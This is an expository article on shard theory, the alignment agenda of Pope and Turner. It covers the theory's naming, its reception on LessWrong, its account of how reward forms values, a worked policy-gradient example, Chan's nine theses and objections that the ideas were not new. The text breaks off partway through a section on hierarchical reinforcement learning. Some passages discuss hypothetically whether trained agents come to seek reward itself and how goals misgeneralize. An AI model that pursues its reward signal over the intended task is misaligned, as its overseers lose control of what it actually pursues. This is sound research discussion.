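# Shard theory as a named alignment agenda: its claims, its critics and the effects of its name

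## How shard theory was introduced and named

Shard theory is an account of how reward shapes values, both in people and in artificial intelligence (AI) systems that learn by trial and error. Quintin Pope, Alex Turner and a small group of collaborators began setting it out in July 2022, in a series of posts on two linked websites, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. They proposed that people and trained AI systems have many "shards" rather than a single fixed goal. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that past reward has strengthened and that is active in some situations and idle in others. Pope and Turner thought this mattered for the safety of advanced AI because much of the worry in that field was about a machine that would ruthlessly pursue one objective in every situation.

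### Alignment and reinforcement learning

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues describe it as making sure that AI systems behave in ways people prefer. They think it is urgent because people now give important work to AI agents whose speed, scale and opacity make them hard to supervise.

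Shard theory mainly concerns systems that learn by reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, a numerical score called the reward follows some of the system's actions, and a learning algorithm uses the score to adjust the system's behaviour. Developers may write a formula to compute the reward or ask people to assign it by judgement. After enough rounds, the system has a policy, a learned rule that turns what it observes into action. Much of shard theory starts from rejecting the inference that the finished agent wants reward, which is easy to draw because textbooks usually describe the purpose of RL as maximising reward.

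Alignment researchers often divide the alignment problem into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment means choosing a training objective that expresses what people want. This is difficult. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix things people want for their own sake with things people believe will lead to them. Inner alignment means getting the trained system to pursue the objective, which can fail even when the objective is sound. A standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game in which researchers rewarded an agent for reaching a coin. During training the coin sat at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to that end whether or not the coin was there. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that a system competently pursues, in new situations, an aim that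 matched the reward only during training.

Turner came to think that the division between inner and outer alignment was a mistake. In December 2022 he published a post titled "Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems".

### How a post gains standing on LessWrong

Pope and Turner published the founding texts of shard theory as forum posts. No journal editor or referee reviewed the posts, so they gained their standing through the forum's own mechanisms.

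Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who was early and prominent in warning about the dangers of AI, started LessWrong in 2009 as a community blog about how to reason better. His essays there attracted many readers who also cared about AI. The LessWrong team also runs the Alignment Forum, a site for alignment researchers. Posts on the Forum automatically appear on LessWrong, with a separate score that only people with Forum voting rights can change.

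LessWrong members vote posts up or down. According to the site's FAQ, an upvote should mean "I want to see more of this", so a member can reasonably upvote a post that he or she thinks is mistaken. The points, called karma, also go to the post's author, and members with more karma cast heavier votes. On the scale described by the contributor jimrandomh and others, an ordinary vote is worth one point from a newcomer and two from someone with 1,000 karma. A "strong vote", which a member casts by holding the button down, is worth between one and sixteen points. A score of 300 may therefore come from far fewer than 300 people, and veterans of the site will have supplied a large part of it.

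LessWrong's moderators also pick about three posts a week as "curated" and email them to a mailing list, which had over 30,000 subscribers by January 2025. Once a year, members nominate older posts, review them, and vote on every post that has at least one review. The moderators use the results to help choose a "best of" collection. When LessWrong announced the review for 2022, it invited reviewers to ask whether a post makes accurate claims and whether it has a subclaim that they could test. This vote comes closer to a judgement of truth than the original votes do, though few people take part. Members published 5,330 posts in 2022, of which 168 reached the final vote. According to LessWrong's *Voting Results for the 2022 Review*, 333 people took part, and the 121 with at least 1,000 karma cast 2,801 of the 5,007 votes.

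### The launch, July to September 2022

A "sequence", in LessWrong's usage, is an ordered set of posts. Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), in *Shard Theory*, opened theirs on 14 July 2022 and gave four authors for it: Pope, Turner, Charles Foster and Logan Smith. The bylines tell a narrower story. Turner, who writes on the site as TurnTrout, put his name to eleven of the twelve posts and Pope to three, while neither Foster nor Smith signed any. (Garrett Baker, who is not among the four, co-wrote one.)

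Pope was a PhD student at Oregon State University, where he applied language-processing techniques to taxonomic and metagenomic data. Turner was a postdoctoral researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley. His doctorate was on RL theory, and he was known for work on why agents that pursue an objective optimally would tend to seek power. By 2021 he had doubts about the view of agents behind that work. He told Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP (2021) that objective maximisation seemed to him "an unnatural or improper frame" for producing the properties one would want in a transformative AI agent.

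The opening post, "Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment", was about method. Turner and Pope complained that alignment researchers often choose a line of work because it sounds appealing, with little evidence that it bears on the problem, and proposed that researchers study people instead. The LessWrong Curated Podcast (2022) released an audio version on 8 August. The second post in the sequence, Turner's "Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome", was slightly older, having been posted on 7 July.

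The post that most readers remember, *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022), followed on 25 July. It argued that trained RL agents will not, in general, come to care mainly about reward. Turner credited the insight to many conversations with Pope and said he was not sure which of them had come up with it. He has since recalled that prominent writers were then forecasting disaster on the assumption that RL agents optimise reward, and he named Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" as a case that nobody else had called out. *The LessWrong 2022 Review* (RobertM, 2023) listed "AGI Ruin" first and Turner's essay fifth by vote total after nominations.

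David Udell, a trainee who had joined the project, published the first general summary, *Shard Theory: An Overview*, on 11 August (Udell, 2022). He called shard theory "a research program" aimed at explaining how the pattern of rewards in training relates to the values an agent ends up with. A research programme, in this sense, is a set of questions, assumptions and methods, whereas a theory makes definite predictions that can be proved wrong. Udell described shard theory in both ways. He wrote that some of its "confident predictions" were ready for testing in current RL agents and that certain puzzles about human learning "might well falsify the theory", but he closed by saying that all the work was still to be done and that the attempt would probably fail. This left readers unsure whether to judge shard theory as a research programme or as a theory.

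Pope and Turner published the main statement of the theory last, on 4 September, in a long post called "The shard theory of human values". They applied the idea to the human brain and tried to use it to explain a range of familiar human quirks. By then the name had been in public use for weeks, and someone else had already published a summary of the theory.

The table lists the posts up to early October in date order. The dates are in universal time and come from LessWrong's *Shard Theory* topic page. The scores are those shown on the two copies of the sequence about three years later.

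| Date (2022) | Post | Byline | LessWrong score | Alignment Forum score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July | Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome | Turner | 95 | 42 |
| 14 July | Humans provide an untapped wealth of evidence about alignment | Turner, Pope | 213 | 59 |
| 25 July | Reward is not the optimization target | Turner | 378 | 94 |
| 8 August | General alignment properties | Turner | 51 | 26 |
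| 13 August | Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment | Pope | 81 | 30 |
| 4 September | The shard theory of human values | Pope, Turner | 261 | 74 |
| 9 September | Understanding and avoiding value drift | Turner | 48 | 23 |
| 6 October | A shot at the diamond-alignment problem | Turner | 95 | 36 |

The essay on reward scored higher than the post that states the theory on both sites. Readers can accept the essay's argument without believing anything about shards, so its popularity is weak evidence that they accepted the rest of the theory. Posts with the same lead author and the same label scored from about 50 points to nearly 400, so the label alone did not guarantee a large audience.

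### Where the name came from

Turner says he proposed the name "shard theory" to Pope when he came to see human values as influences on decision-making that particular contexts activate. "Shards of value" seemed to him the obvious term for them, he says, and he took the word from an old LessWrong favourite.

That source is Yudkowsky's (2007) essay about evolution, *Thou Art Godshatter*. He asked why people do not consciously try to maximise their inclusive genetic fitness, the only quantity that natural selection optimises. He answered that evolution could not build the concept of fitness into a brain. Instead, it built brains that find certain things rewarding, such as sugar, fat, sex and status, because those things once went along with successful reproduction. People now want them for their own sake, and will happily have sex with birth control. "One pure utility function splintered into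 a thousand shards of desire", he wrote. A utility function is a single scale on which an agent ranks outcomes.

Turner borrowed Yudkowsky's image of splintering but applied it to a different process. Yudkowsky described evolution's single criterion splintering over the history of a species, whereas Turner and Pope describe shards forming within a single lifetime or training run, as reward strengthens whatever the learner was doing. The two accounts are closer than they may look, because in Yudkowsky's account evolution also acts through reward, and the animal learns for itself how to get more apples off the tree. Still, it is a little odd that the sequence takes its name from an essay on evolution and also contains Pope's "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI".

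Turner had further reasons, which come from crystals:

- A real crystal can look different from one face to another, and a value can have facets that show in different situations.
- Crystals grow, and so do shards when reward keeps arriving. His example is a "banana-shard" that leads a person to eat more bananas, which brings more reward, which strengthens the shard.
- The word suggests something rigid but incomplete, a piece of a whole. Turner guessed that the whole would be whatever single utility function a person's shards might eventually settle on, after reflection and bargaining among themselves.
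- Once a crystal lattice has started to form, its later shape becomes easier to predict. He expected an early set of shards likewise to steer the future towards its own growth.

The last of these is a conjecture about how minds develop, not just a label. Someone who adopts the word "shard" with its crystal associations may also come to accept the conjecture.

People joked that Turner had chosen the name "shard theory" because it "sounds sick". He replied that this was not the only reason, without denying that the sound played a part.

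### Team Shard

The name soon referred to a group as well. In 2022, trainees mentored by the alignment researcher John Wentworth took up shard theory at SERI MATS (ML Alignment Theory Scholars, now usually called MATS), a training programme that the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative helped to run. Newcomers to alignment went to Berkeley, studied the field and then worked under an established researcher for roughly a summer.

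Udell introduced the group to the public in *Team Shard Status Report* (2022), posted on 9 August, two days before his overview. Its core members were Udell, Michael Einhorn and Pope. He also described a wider, "nebulous" collective that was "on paper" part of Wentworth's programme but in practice spread across the Berkeley alignment community. He wrote playfully that people spoke the name "in hushed, mildly confused tones" at gatherings of effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to do good by evidence and calculation), and he ended with adapted song lyrics, but he also set out a serious plan. The team would explain the theory, register its predictions in advance and run RL experiments to test them. It would also build up tools for looking inside language models so that later experiments could reveal more.

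Membership remained loosely defined. When Filan asked about the research community on AXRP (2023), Pope said that the people who called themselves shard theorists were primarily himself and Turner. Each led one of the two projects then running explicitly under the name, and MATS trainees did much of the work. Pope said that the neuroscience-minded researcher Steven Byrnes had similar ideas but did not use the label. He said that Nora Belrose, a research lead at the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, supported her own version of the theory. He did not want to label her a member of Team Shard but would welcome her "if she would identify as such", a condition that did not specify what a member had to believe.

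The name "Team Shard" now covers work beyond shard theory. Turner and Alex Cloud use it for the MATS stream they mentor, which Cloud, a former trainee, joined as co-mentor in the programme's seventh round. They also sell Team Shard shirts and reserve the coloured ones for members. The research they list for the stream includes ways to steer language models and to make them forget dangerous knowledge. An applicant could work on either without holding any view about how people acquire their values.

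### First reactions

On 14 October 2022 CHAI, Turner's employer, posted a short summary of the September post under the title *The Shard Theory of Human Values*. The summary illustrated the theory with a friend's smile, which rewards a person and so strengthens the thoughts that led to the meeting. It noted that a CHAI postdoc had co-written the post, but did not assess the argument. Because CHAI was announcing its own researcher's work, the summary is weak evidence of what outside specialists thought of the theory.

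Critics were already raising objections, including that the ideas were not new. One reader, who signed off with "Hail Team Shard", commented under the status report that after reading a good deal of the material they were still not sure how it differed from mesa-optimisation, an older term for when training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach its own aim.

Others doubted whether shard theory made any claim definite enough to test. In *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims*, Lang (2023) came to think it was confused to ask what shard theory predicts or whether one agrees with it. He proposed treating it as "a bag of related claims" and evaluating each separately.

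Some critics thought the claims were definite enough to assess, and false. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published "Contra shard theory, in the context of the diamond maximizer problem" on 13 October, the day before CHAI's notice. A week later, the psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that shard theory's account of people was wrong because human values are heritable.

These objections conflict, since a claim too vague to test cannot also be shown false, but critics who raised different objections may have been thinking of different parts of shard theory. The name made it easy to do so. Shard theory had become a branded agenda, a set of claims and projects that people presented, credited and judged together under one distinctive label. Whether the claims were true is a separate question from whether the label, and some people's attachment to it, helped anyone find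 out which ones were.

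## How the proponents say reward forms values

Pope and Turner base their account of human values on three assumptions about the brain. As CHAI noted, they started from existing theories such as predictive processing, the view that the brain constantly tries to predict its next sensory input.

- The cortex, the outer part of the brain that does much of a person's learning and planning, starts life mostly random. The genome lays down its general plan and the rules by which it learns, but no particular beliefs or aims.
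- The brain does self-supervised learning. It predicts its own sensory input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and corrects itself, with no teacher involved.
- The brain does reinforcement learning. Circuits that the genome specifies release reward after certain simple events, such as sugar touching the tongue, and the brain then strengthens the activity that seems to have led there. Working out which activity deserves the strengthening is called credit assignment.

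On AXRP, Daniel Filan put the first assumption to Pope as the claim that the cortex is "randomly scrambled" at birth. Pope softened it, answering that the genome does specify a structure but that the specification contains little information about behaviour. The proponents also accept that newborns do some things by instinct. Udell attributes what babies can do from the start to reflexes and other simple automatic functions of the brainstem.

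The two kinds of learning play different roles. Udell argues that reward arrives too rarely to turn a random network into a competent one in a complicated world, whereas prediction gives constant feedback. Pope sees the same division in language models, which get most of their ability from predicting text. Developers then use a relatively small amount of RL to direct that ability.

### Why the genome cannot simply build values in

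Turner's *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) argues that evolution could not have wired the important values in directly. It begins with a problem that an AI designer would face.

A designer who wants an AI to value trees cannot write a rule before training that counts the trees in the AI's model of the world. The AI has no such model yet, and nobody can say in advance which part of the network will hold the concept of a tree, or in what form. Turner thinks the same limit applies to the genome and the brain. People learn the concept of death, and they do not all store it in the same predictable place, so the genome cannot contain an instruction that amounts to "when this circuit is active, the person is thinking about death, so produce fear".

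Turner inferred from this argument that the genome cannot specify a circuit that detects when people are thinking about their family, about cheating on a partner, or about whether someone outranks them. It cannot detect a sunk cost either, so it cannot directly wire in the tendency to persist with something because of what has already been spent on it. But it can access signals that arrive at fixed places, such as the nerve cells leading out of the retina. Turner was willing to suppose that the genome attaches a crude detector of cute faces to these cells and that the detector triggers reward. People would have to learn to care about a particular child from signals as simple as that one.

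One objection is that concepts may settle in roughly the same relative places in everyone's brain, which would let the genome locate them. Turner answered that brain functions are arranged very differently in people blind from birth. A circuit wired to the place where sighted people represent the concept of a person would miss it in a blind person, yet blind people care about others. He admitted that this rules out only one kind of circuit. He first put the chance that the genome accesses several interesting mental events at 4%, then at 8% after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and at 3% by the end of August 2022. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, which is substantial doubt about a premise that much of the theory depends on. He raised it because a new training technique called gradient routing seemed able to steer what a network learns into roughly chosen regions, though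 he did not claim that the genome does anything similar.

One LessWrong reviewer called the essay influential and confused. The reviewer pointed out that evolution had built much of the brain's control circuitry before there was any cortex, and that it tied the newer regions to the older ones through signals about the state of the body. The cortex learns to predict those signals, which is why the mere thought of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon sets off old fear circuits. A respondent conceded that the genome may have more access than the essay supposed, but asked for evidence that it reaches abstract concepts. By the reviewer's own description, the brain has to learn to connect the armed stranger with the old fear circuit, and Turner's account depends on that kind of learning. The two sides disagree more about how firmly the old circuitry guides the learning.

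Turner considered three possibilities: evolution found a way to reach learned concepts and AI designers could copy it, evolution found a way they could not copy, or evolution found no way and human values form by some other route. He favoured the third. If he is right, people grow up caring about friends, dogs and strangers under a reward system that cannot detect thoughts about any of them, and AI designers might likewise be able to make an AI care about human welfare without first locating that concept inside its network.

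### From a reflex to a value

Pope and Turner explain the other route with a story about a baby and a pouch of juice. They offer it as speculation about the mechanism.

Suppose that the genome supplies a circuit that releases reward when a hungry baby tastes sugar. The baby happens to grab a juice pouch within reach and takes a sip. The circuit fires, and credit assignment strengthens whatever in her brain led her to grab the pouch. After some repetitions, she has a trained reflex to reach for a pouch when one appears in front of her. The reflex doesn't help when the pouch is behind her, because it doesn't represent juice that she can't see.

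Meanwhile, self-supervised learning is giving her a rough model of the room. At some point, when the model includes juice behind her, she happens to turn round. Seeing the pouch triggers the old reflex, and she drinks. Because she turned before the reward, credit assignment also strengthens turning round when she believes the juice is behind her. Her behaviour now depends on what she believes about the room as well as what she can see.

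Planning develops from this. By predicting her own sensations, the baby has already learned what her movements tend to cause. Reward can therefore strengthen rules such as "if this movement would bring the juice into view, make it". Enough of these rules amount to a crude planner, which she can use for purposes other than getting juice.

By then other rewards have built up other tendencies, such as an interest in toys and in friendly adults. A baby who kept turning back and forth between the juice and the adult would get neither, so reward favours some way of settling on a single plan. Pope and Turner call this "bidding". When the baby's juice-related tendencies are active, they make her more likely to carry out plans that lead to juice, and may make her less likely to carry out plans that do not. The proponents did not say exactly how the bids combine or how much weight each one has, although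 the word suggests an auction.

A shard, on this account, is all the tendencies that similar rewards have built up and that certain situations activate. The baby's reaching, turning and planning for juice together make up its "juice-shard". One component, such as the original reaching reflex, is a "subshard". In shard theory, a value is an influence of this kind, so it is closer to a desire than to a considered view of what is good.

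Udell uses a lollipop as his example and pays more attention to how crude the reward system might be. He imagines credit assignment that compares the last thirty seconds of brain activity with what came just before and strengthens everything that changed. This method would strengthen many things by accident, such as a random twitch that accompanied the movement that brought the lollipop to the mouth. But twitching does not reliably lead to lollipops, so later experience would not keep reinforcing it, and at most it would survive as a tic. Looking for bright red discs does lead to lollipops, and so does crying until an adult brings one. Udell concluded that a simple learner picks up many different stand-ins for reward, including almost any that it can represent and that help it get a little more reward. If so, it should not be hard to get an agent to pick up one particular value, as long as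 acting on that value leads to extra reward during training, but the agent would pick up many others at the same time.

### Bargaining between shards

In an adult, the shards are larger and draw on a much richer picture of the world. Udell thinks some of them are capable enough that game theory can describe how they interact, with each affecting what the others can get. He argues that several ordinary facts about people make more sense on this view than on the view that each person has a single fixed scale of preferences.

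One of Udell's examples is a student who turns down the best-paid route into law because she fears it would make her more selfish. If her preferences were fixed, this fear would be hard to explain, because the money would help her whatever she wanted. On his account, years of reward in a big law firm would strengthen her selfish shard at the expense of her other shards, which can still outweigh it today. He explains in the same way why most people stay off heroin although they know how strongly it would stimulate their reward circuits. Their present values would fare badly if they became users. A drinker who avoids the bar for weeks and then binges has a shard for alcohol that the other shards keep inactive by keeping drink out of sight. The shard becomes active when the drinker eventually sees a drink.

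He also uses shards to explain moral philosophy. Shards that bargain well might look for a single rule that satisfies each of them in the situations where it is active. The rule's implications elsewhere would not affect the bargain. This resembles how philosophers test a theory against their intuitions about familiar cases and then find that it has strange implications for unfamiliar ones.

Udell did not reject utility functions but saw a handful of shards as a rough, compressed version of one. A complete ranking of possible worlds, he argued, is far too big to fit in a brain. If shards bargained perfectly, the person would behave much like someone maximising a blend of their values. He also said the theory could not explain why older people seem better at recognising which of their past actions were mistakes, sometimes long afterwards and without any fresh punishment. The reward circuits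 are too simple to have learned this, and Udell had only a sketch of how the shards might make up for it.

Pope gave a somewhat different description of values on AXRP, saying that they affect both which plans occur to people and how people rank those plans. Someone asked how to get their mother out of a burning building will think of firefighters carrying her out. They will probably not think of an explosion that throws her body clear, though that also gets her out. Their values have already narrowed the options before they compare any plans. Filan objected that plans also come to mind because they are easy or habitual, which has little to do with values. Pope replied that the difference between values and other tendencies lies partly in which tendencies other people approve of, and partly in which ones a person wants to keep. Someone may happily take a pill that makes them better at programming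 in JavaScript than in Python, but would not want one that made them a worse person.

### What a reward does to a policy

The baby's brain strengthened activity related to pouches, turning and reaching. She was not thinking about her sugar circuit, so her brain had no such thought to strengthen. Turner's essay on reward makes the same claim about artificial agents, and the arithmetic of a standard training method illustrates it.

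In a policy-gradient method, the policy gives each available action a probability and the agent picks an action accordingly. In the simplest version, the rule for adjusting the policy afterwards is:

change in θ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the policy's parameters, which are its adjustable numbers. The developer sets the step size α, and R is the reward. The probability that the policy gave to the chosen action a in situation s is π(a | s). The last term, the gradient of the logarithm of that probability, is the direction to move the parameters to make the same action more likely next time. The change in the parameters is therefore proportional to the reward times that gradient.

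For example, an agent might have two actions, A and B. Its only parameters are two scores called logits, one for each action, and an action's probability is proportional to e raised to its logit. Both logits start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The step size for updates is 1. The agent picks A and receives a reward of 1.

For a policy of this kind, the gradient for the chosen action's logit is 1 minus that action's probability, or 0.5. The gradient for the other action's logit is the negative of that action's probability, or −0.5. With a reward of 1 and a step size of 1, each logit changes by its gradient, so A's rises to 0.5 and B's falls to −0.5. The new probability of A is e^0.5 ÷ (e^0.5 + e^−0.5), which is about 1.65 ÷ 2.26, or 73%. If the agent picks A again and gets the same reward, the probability rises to about 82%.

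Reward changed the agent, but only as a number in the algorithm's calculation. The agent did not have to observe, predict or want it. A reward of 2 would have brought the probability of A to 88%, as would a reward of 1 with a step size of 2, so in this rule reward sets the size of the change. Turner compares reward to a chisel that cuts grooves into the agent.

The agent's updates also depend on which actions it takes. Suppose a third action, pressing a button, gives a reward of 100. Until the agent presses the button, that reward does not enter into any update. Whenever a positive reward follows A or B, the button's logit falls a little, because making one action more likely makes the others less likely. The agent could become very settled in its habits without the largest reward ever affecting it.

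The textbooks are still right in the sense that, averaged over the agent's random choices, the rule moves the parameters in the direction that most quickly raises expected reward. Turner accepted that training selects for reward, but denied that the agent must therefore aim at it. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers reward without the task to the task without reward. A person with this preference would rather have their reward circuits fire without eating any pizza than eat pizza without the reward. He argued that we can't conclude from selection alone that training will produce such an agent. For example, if an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

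What the agent ends up wanting would then depend on what it was thinking about when the reward arrived. Someone who eats the pizza while thinking about how rewarding it will be may well come to care more about reward itself. Turner expected most learning to begin with thoughts about other things. He imagined a robot whose trainers press a reward button when it puts rubbish in the bin. Early on, the robot's computations concern rubbish and bins, so the button strengthens those. If the robot later becomes clever enough to understand the button, it can foresee that pressing it would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves the rubbish on the floor. Since it cares about the rubbish, it has a reason to leave the button alone. Turner thought intelligent agents would probably want reward to some extent, but only weakly.

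The arithmetic shows that an agent can learn from reward without having reward as its goal. It cannot show which goals a large network will learn. Those depend partly on what the network has already learned when RL begins, and Turner has since conceded that language models already have a concept of reward by then, which is relevant to the later dispute over reward-seeking. In 2023 he also added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with an explicit model of the world.

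### Chan's nine theses

In December 2022 Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher outside Team Shard, summarized the theory in nine theses. He had talked to Turner several times and received comments from Charles Foster, but he warned that he was probably misrepresenting the group in places.

The last column of the table shows whether each thesis depends on the idea of a shard. A thesis is independent of the idea if someone who had never heard of shards could state it and believe it. Chan did not sort the theses this way.

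| | Thesis | Needs the concept of a shard? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shards make a good model of what agents consist of | Yes |
| 2 | Shards mostly care about things in the agent's model of the world, rather than sensations or reward | Yes, as worded |
| 3 | Active shards bid for plans, in ways that RL has shaped | Yes |
| 4 | The reward function is a poor guide to what a trained agent aims at | No |
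| 5 | Shards that pursue goals strategically will take control | Yes |
| 6 | An agent's values depend heavily on the order of its experiences and little on its architecture | No |
| 7 | Developers can reliably shape an agent's final values by changing when they give reward | No |
| 8 | Goal misgeneralization is not a problem for alignment | No |
| 9 | Shard theory is a good model of how people form values | Yes |

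The second thesis is a borderline case, because someone could claim, without mentioning shards, that trained agents come to care about objects in the world.

Chan explained the third thesis by contrasting it with older pictures of the mind as a committee of small agents, each with its own goal and plans. By default, a shard does no planning. The baby's juice-shard might bring a memory of juice to mind, because doing so has led to juice before, but it would not invent a new way of influencing the baby. The fifth thesis allows for exceptions. A commitment to staying healthy may operate in almost every situation, and it may lead a person to walk home by a route that avoids the sweet shop. The taste for sweets is then neither acted on nor strengthened by reward, so it loses influence over time. The word "shard" thus covers both a baby's reflex and an adult's settled commitment, and Chan could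 not find a precise definition of what they have in common.

The sixth and seventh theses are in tension. If values depend heavily on the order of experience, small accidents early in training could lead two similar agents to develop different values. Developers could still control the result, but only if they understood the possible paths well enough to choose among them. The proponents were betting that developers would gain that understanding. Chan regarded the seventh thesis as fairly controversial, since most other approaches to alignment assume that nobody can plan training this well without strong further tools, such as a way to read a network's thoughts.

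The eighth claim is narrower than its complacent wording suggests. Shard theorists expected trained agents to end up with aims that differ from the reward function. They thought that developers who understood the process could use this difference to train an agent with good values, even with a reward function that did not itself express them.

Theses 4, 6, 7 and 8 are most directly about how to train an AI, and none of them depends on the claim that agents consist of shards. An experiment that confirmed all four would not settle whether that claim is true. A reader could also reject the account of the baby and still accept nearly everything the proponents wanted to tell AI developers.

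### What the proponents hoped to gain

Turner's essay advised against looking for an objective that would be safe for a machine to maximise. If trained agents do not maximise their reward functions, nobody needs to write a reward function that would stay safe however hard an agent maximised it. Developers would instead use reward as a schedule of reinforcement, and ask which habits of thought each reward is likely to strengthen. Turner applied this approach in a hypothetical plan for training an AI to care about diamonds.

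Shard theory's proponents study how people form values because people are the only generally intelligent creatures known to have human values. Pope's modest reason for doing so, he told AXRP, is that anyone who wants an AI to respect human values should know what those values are and how they change. His ambitious reason is that the best way to align an AI may be to have it form values by the same process as people, as far as possible.

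Pope explained the second by comparing it to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours and shapes better than a human copyist could. But if what mattered was the texture of the brushwork or the smell of the paint, the photograph captures none of it, while a copyist working with a brush captures at least some. Pope thinks human values are similar. He worries about the parts that nobody has thought to specify, and he thinks repeating the process that produced the original gives some chance of reproducing those parts too.

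The argument works only if AI training resembles human learning closely enough. Pope said that the main mechanism of human learning is "basically loss minimization/reward signals", and that both processes combine a lot of prediction with a little RL. He also cited recent work that mixed feedback on human preferences into a language model's early training rather than adding it at the end, which he thought was closer to how a child's reward circuits operate from birth. These similarities are in the method of learning and leave out the particular rewards that evolution supplied. A process can resemble human learning in general outline and still produce quite different values if it starts from different rewards.

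Filan asked why researchers should not instead look for a way to make an AI pursue whatever its users want, which would spare them from reproducing human development. Pope doubted that any such method exists. In his view, learning processes produce goals, and nobody has shown how to give a mind an arbitrary one. He also observed that no cleaner way of engineering intelligence, nor any other alternative to deep learning, could yet do much.

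Udell hoped that partial success would still be valuable. If an AI has a single goal and that goal is slightly wrong, it may leave nothing that people value. Udell thought an AI could instead have some shards that cared about human interests among many that cared about alien things, and that the human-friendly shards would represent people's interests when the shards bargained. They might win only a small share of what the AI did, but he thought a small share of all the resources a future civilisation could reach would still be enormous, and that experiments on present-day systems could steadily increase that share.

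Udell's hope is hard to reconcile with his own account of bargaining, though. He wrote that strategic shards bypass weaker ones whose aims conflict with theirs. A mild fondness for people that the AI felt only in certain situations might therefore lose all influence. Developers would need to instil a concern for people that was strong enough, and active in enough situations, to compete with whatever else training had produced. That requires the reliable control over values that Chan's seventh thesis claims.

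## The objection that the ideas were not new

Jan Kulveit made this objection most fully, in a review of the September post that states the theory. AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024) introduces him as principal investigator of the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group and a former research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute. He thought most of the post's claims were true, or nearly so, and that their popularity had done some good by getting people at AI companies to think about the structure of human values. But he wrote that "almost none of the claims which are true are original", and said most were already in the literature on predictive processing or in work that treats the mind as several agents. He thought the new claims were mostly confused, and gave as examples some "naive" intuitions about RL and the argument about the genome. He also called Turner's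 essay on the genome influential and confused. He complained that the theory's vocabulary did not match that of existing research, which would make it hard for alignment researchers to find that research and for people from other fields to contribute.

Richard Ngo denied that shard theory was a theory at all. He said its literal content seemed to reframe what many machine-learning researchers, especially sceptics of deep learning, already assume about neural networks. They assume that a trained network is just a set of heuristics, or rules of thumb.

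The objection matters for finding evidence as well as for assigning credit, though it does not show that shard theory is false. If shards compete for control in the way that neuroscientists have long said parts of the brain do, then decades of experiments are relevant to shard theory, and a reader who knows only the word "shard" will miss them.

It also matters whether the supposed novelty is a new claim, a new combination of known claims, or an application of known claims to a new problem. Kulveit and Ngo were talking mainly about new claims. Udell had been modest about those from the start, writing in his overview that one could think of shard theory as "simply applying the modern ML [machine learning] lens to the question of value learning".

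### Minds made of many parts

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, proposed that a mind consists of many small processes called agents, none of them intelligent by itself. In his running example of a child playing with blocks, an agent called Builder makes a tower by using simpler agents that find a block, grasp it and put it in place. Another agent, Wrecker, prompts the child to knock it down. Minsky also suggested that when someone solves a problem, the brain forms a connection, called a "K-line", that can later reactivate the same agents. He had also introduced the term "credit assignment" to the field in a 1961 paper.

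The idea that competing parts of a mind are built from simpler parts, and become active in particular circumstances, was at least 36 years old when Pope and Turner published. They differ from Minsky over where the parts come from. Minsky thought that intelligence came from many different mechanisms and that no single principle would explain it. Pope and Turner try to derive nearly everything from prediction and reward acting on a cortex that starts out mostly random.

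Kaj Sotala's work is closer to shard theory in both date and content. Starting in 2019, he published a series of LessWrong posts about "subagents", parts of a person that want different things. In his summary, Chan contrasted shards with subagents, which he took to be fairly rational agents, perhaps with some goals hard-wired by evolution. Shards do not plan by default, learn their behaviour, and may be inactive most of the time.

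Sotala replied that his own subagents already fitted much of this description, and that they too could be inactive except in a few situations. In one of his posts, subagents submit competing bids to a selection mechanism, which chooses among them partly by reinforcement learning and partly by how well each has predicted in the past. He had also distinguished "goal-directed" subagents from "habitual" ones, which mostly carry out strategies that reward has strengthened. In another post he argued that some apparent planning may come from learned rules about what enters consciousness. For example, a person whose anger has often caused harm may learn to feel confused when anger begins. It then looks as if a "confusion" subagent wants to stop the anger, though no part of the person has planned this.

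Chan conceded the point and said he should have reviewed Sotala's posts. He had based his idea of subagents on formal work in AI safety and on an essay by John Wentworth, Team Shard's mentor. He now thought Sotala's model was closer to shard theory than to the subagent models he usually had in mind.

One remaining difference may be whether each part has its own model of the world. The September post says that shards are "not full subagents". When a reader asked what this meant, one of the post's authors guessed that even the most advanced shards would not have private world models, and said the phrase was meant to stop readers from imagining little people in the head. Another commenter challenged the guess, pointing to therapies in which people talk to "parts" of themselves that seem to have their own view of things.

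The commenter also cited a hypothesis by the neuroscientists Michael Shadlen and Daphna Shohamy that people choose between options by retrieving memories from separate networks. The networks have to take turns because only a few channels lead to the part of the brain that weighs the evidence. On that view, the memory that juice tastes sweet is a small model of the world. The memories of adults teaching the child to say "thank you" would form a separate model, with no information about juice. Each shard would then have something like a private model after all. The author had offered the guess while admitting a lack of evidence about advanced shards, so it is a weak basis for a claim of originality.

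### Bids and contexts

Another reader noticed a resemblance to hierarchical reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose among whole routines as well as single movements. The reader cited a paper from 1999 by Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh. They defined a routine, which they called an option, by three things:

option = (I, π, β)

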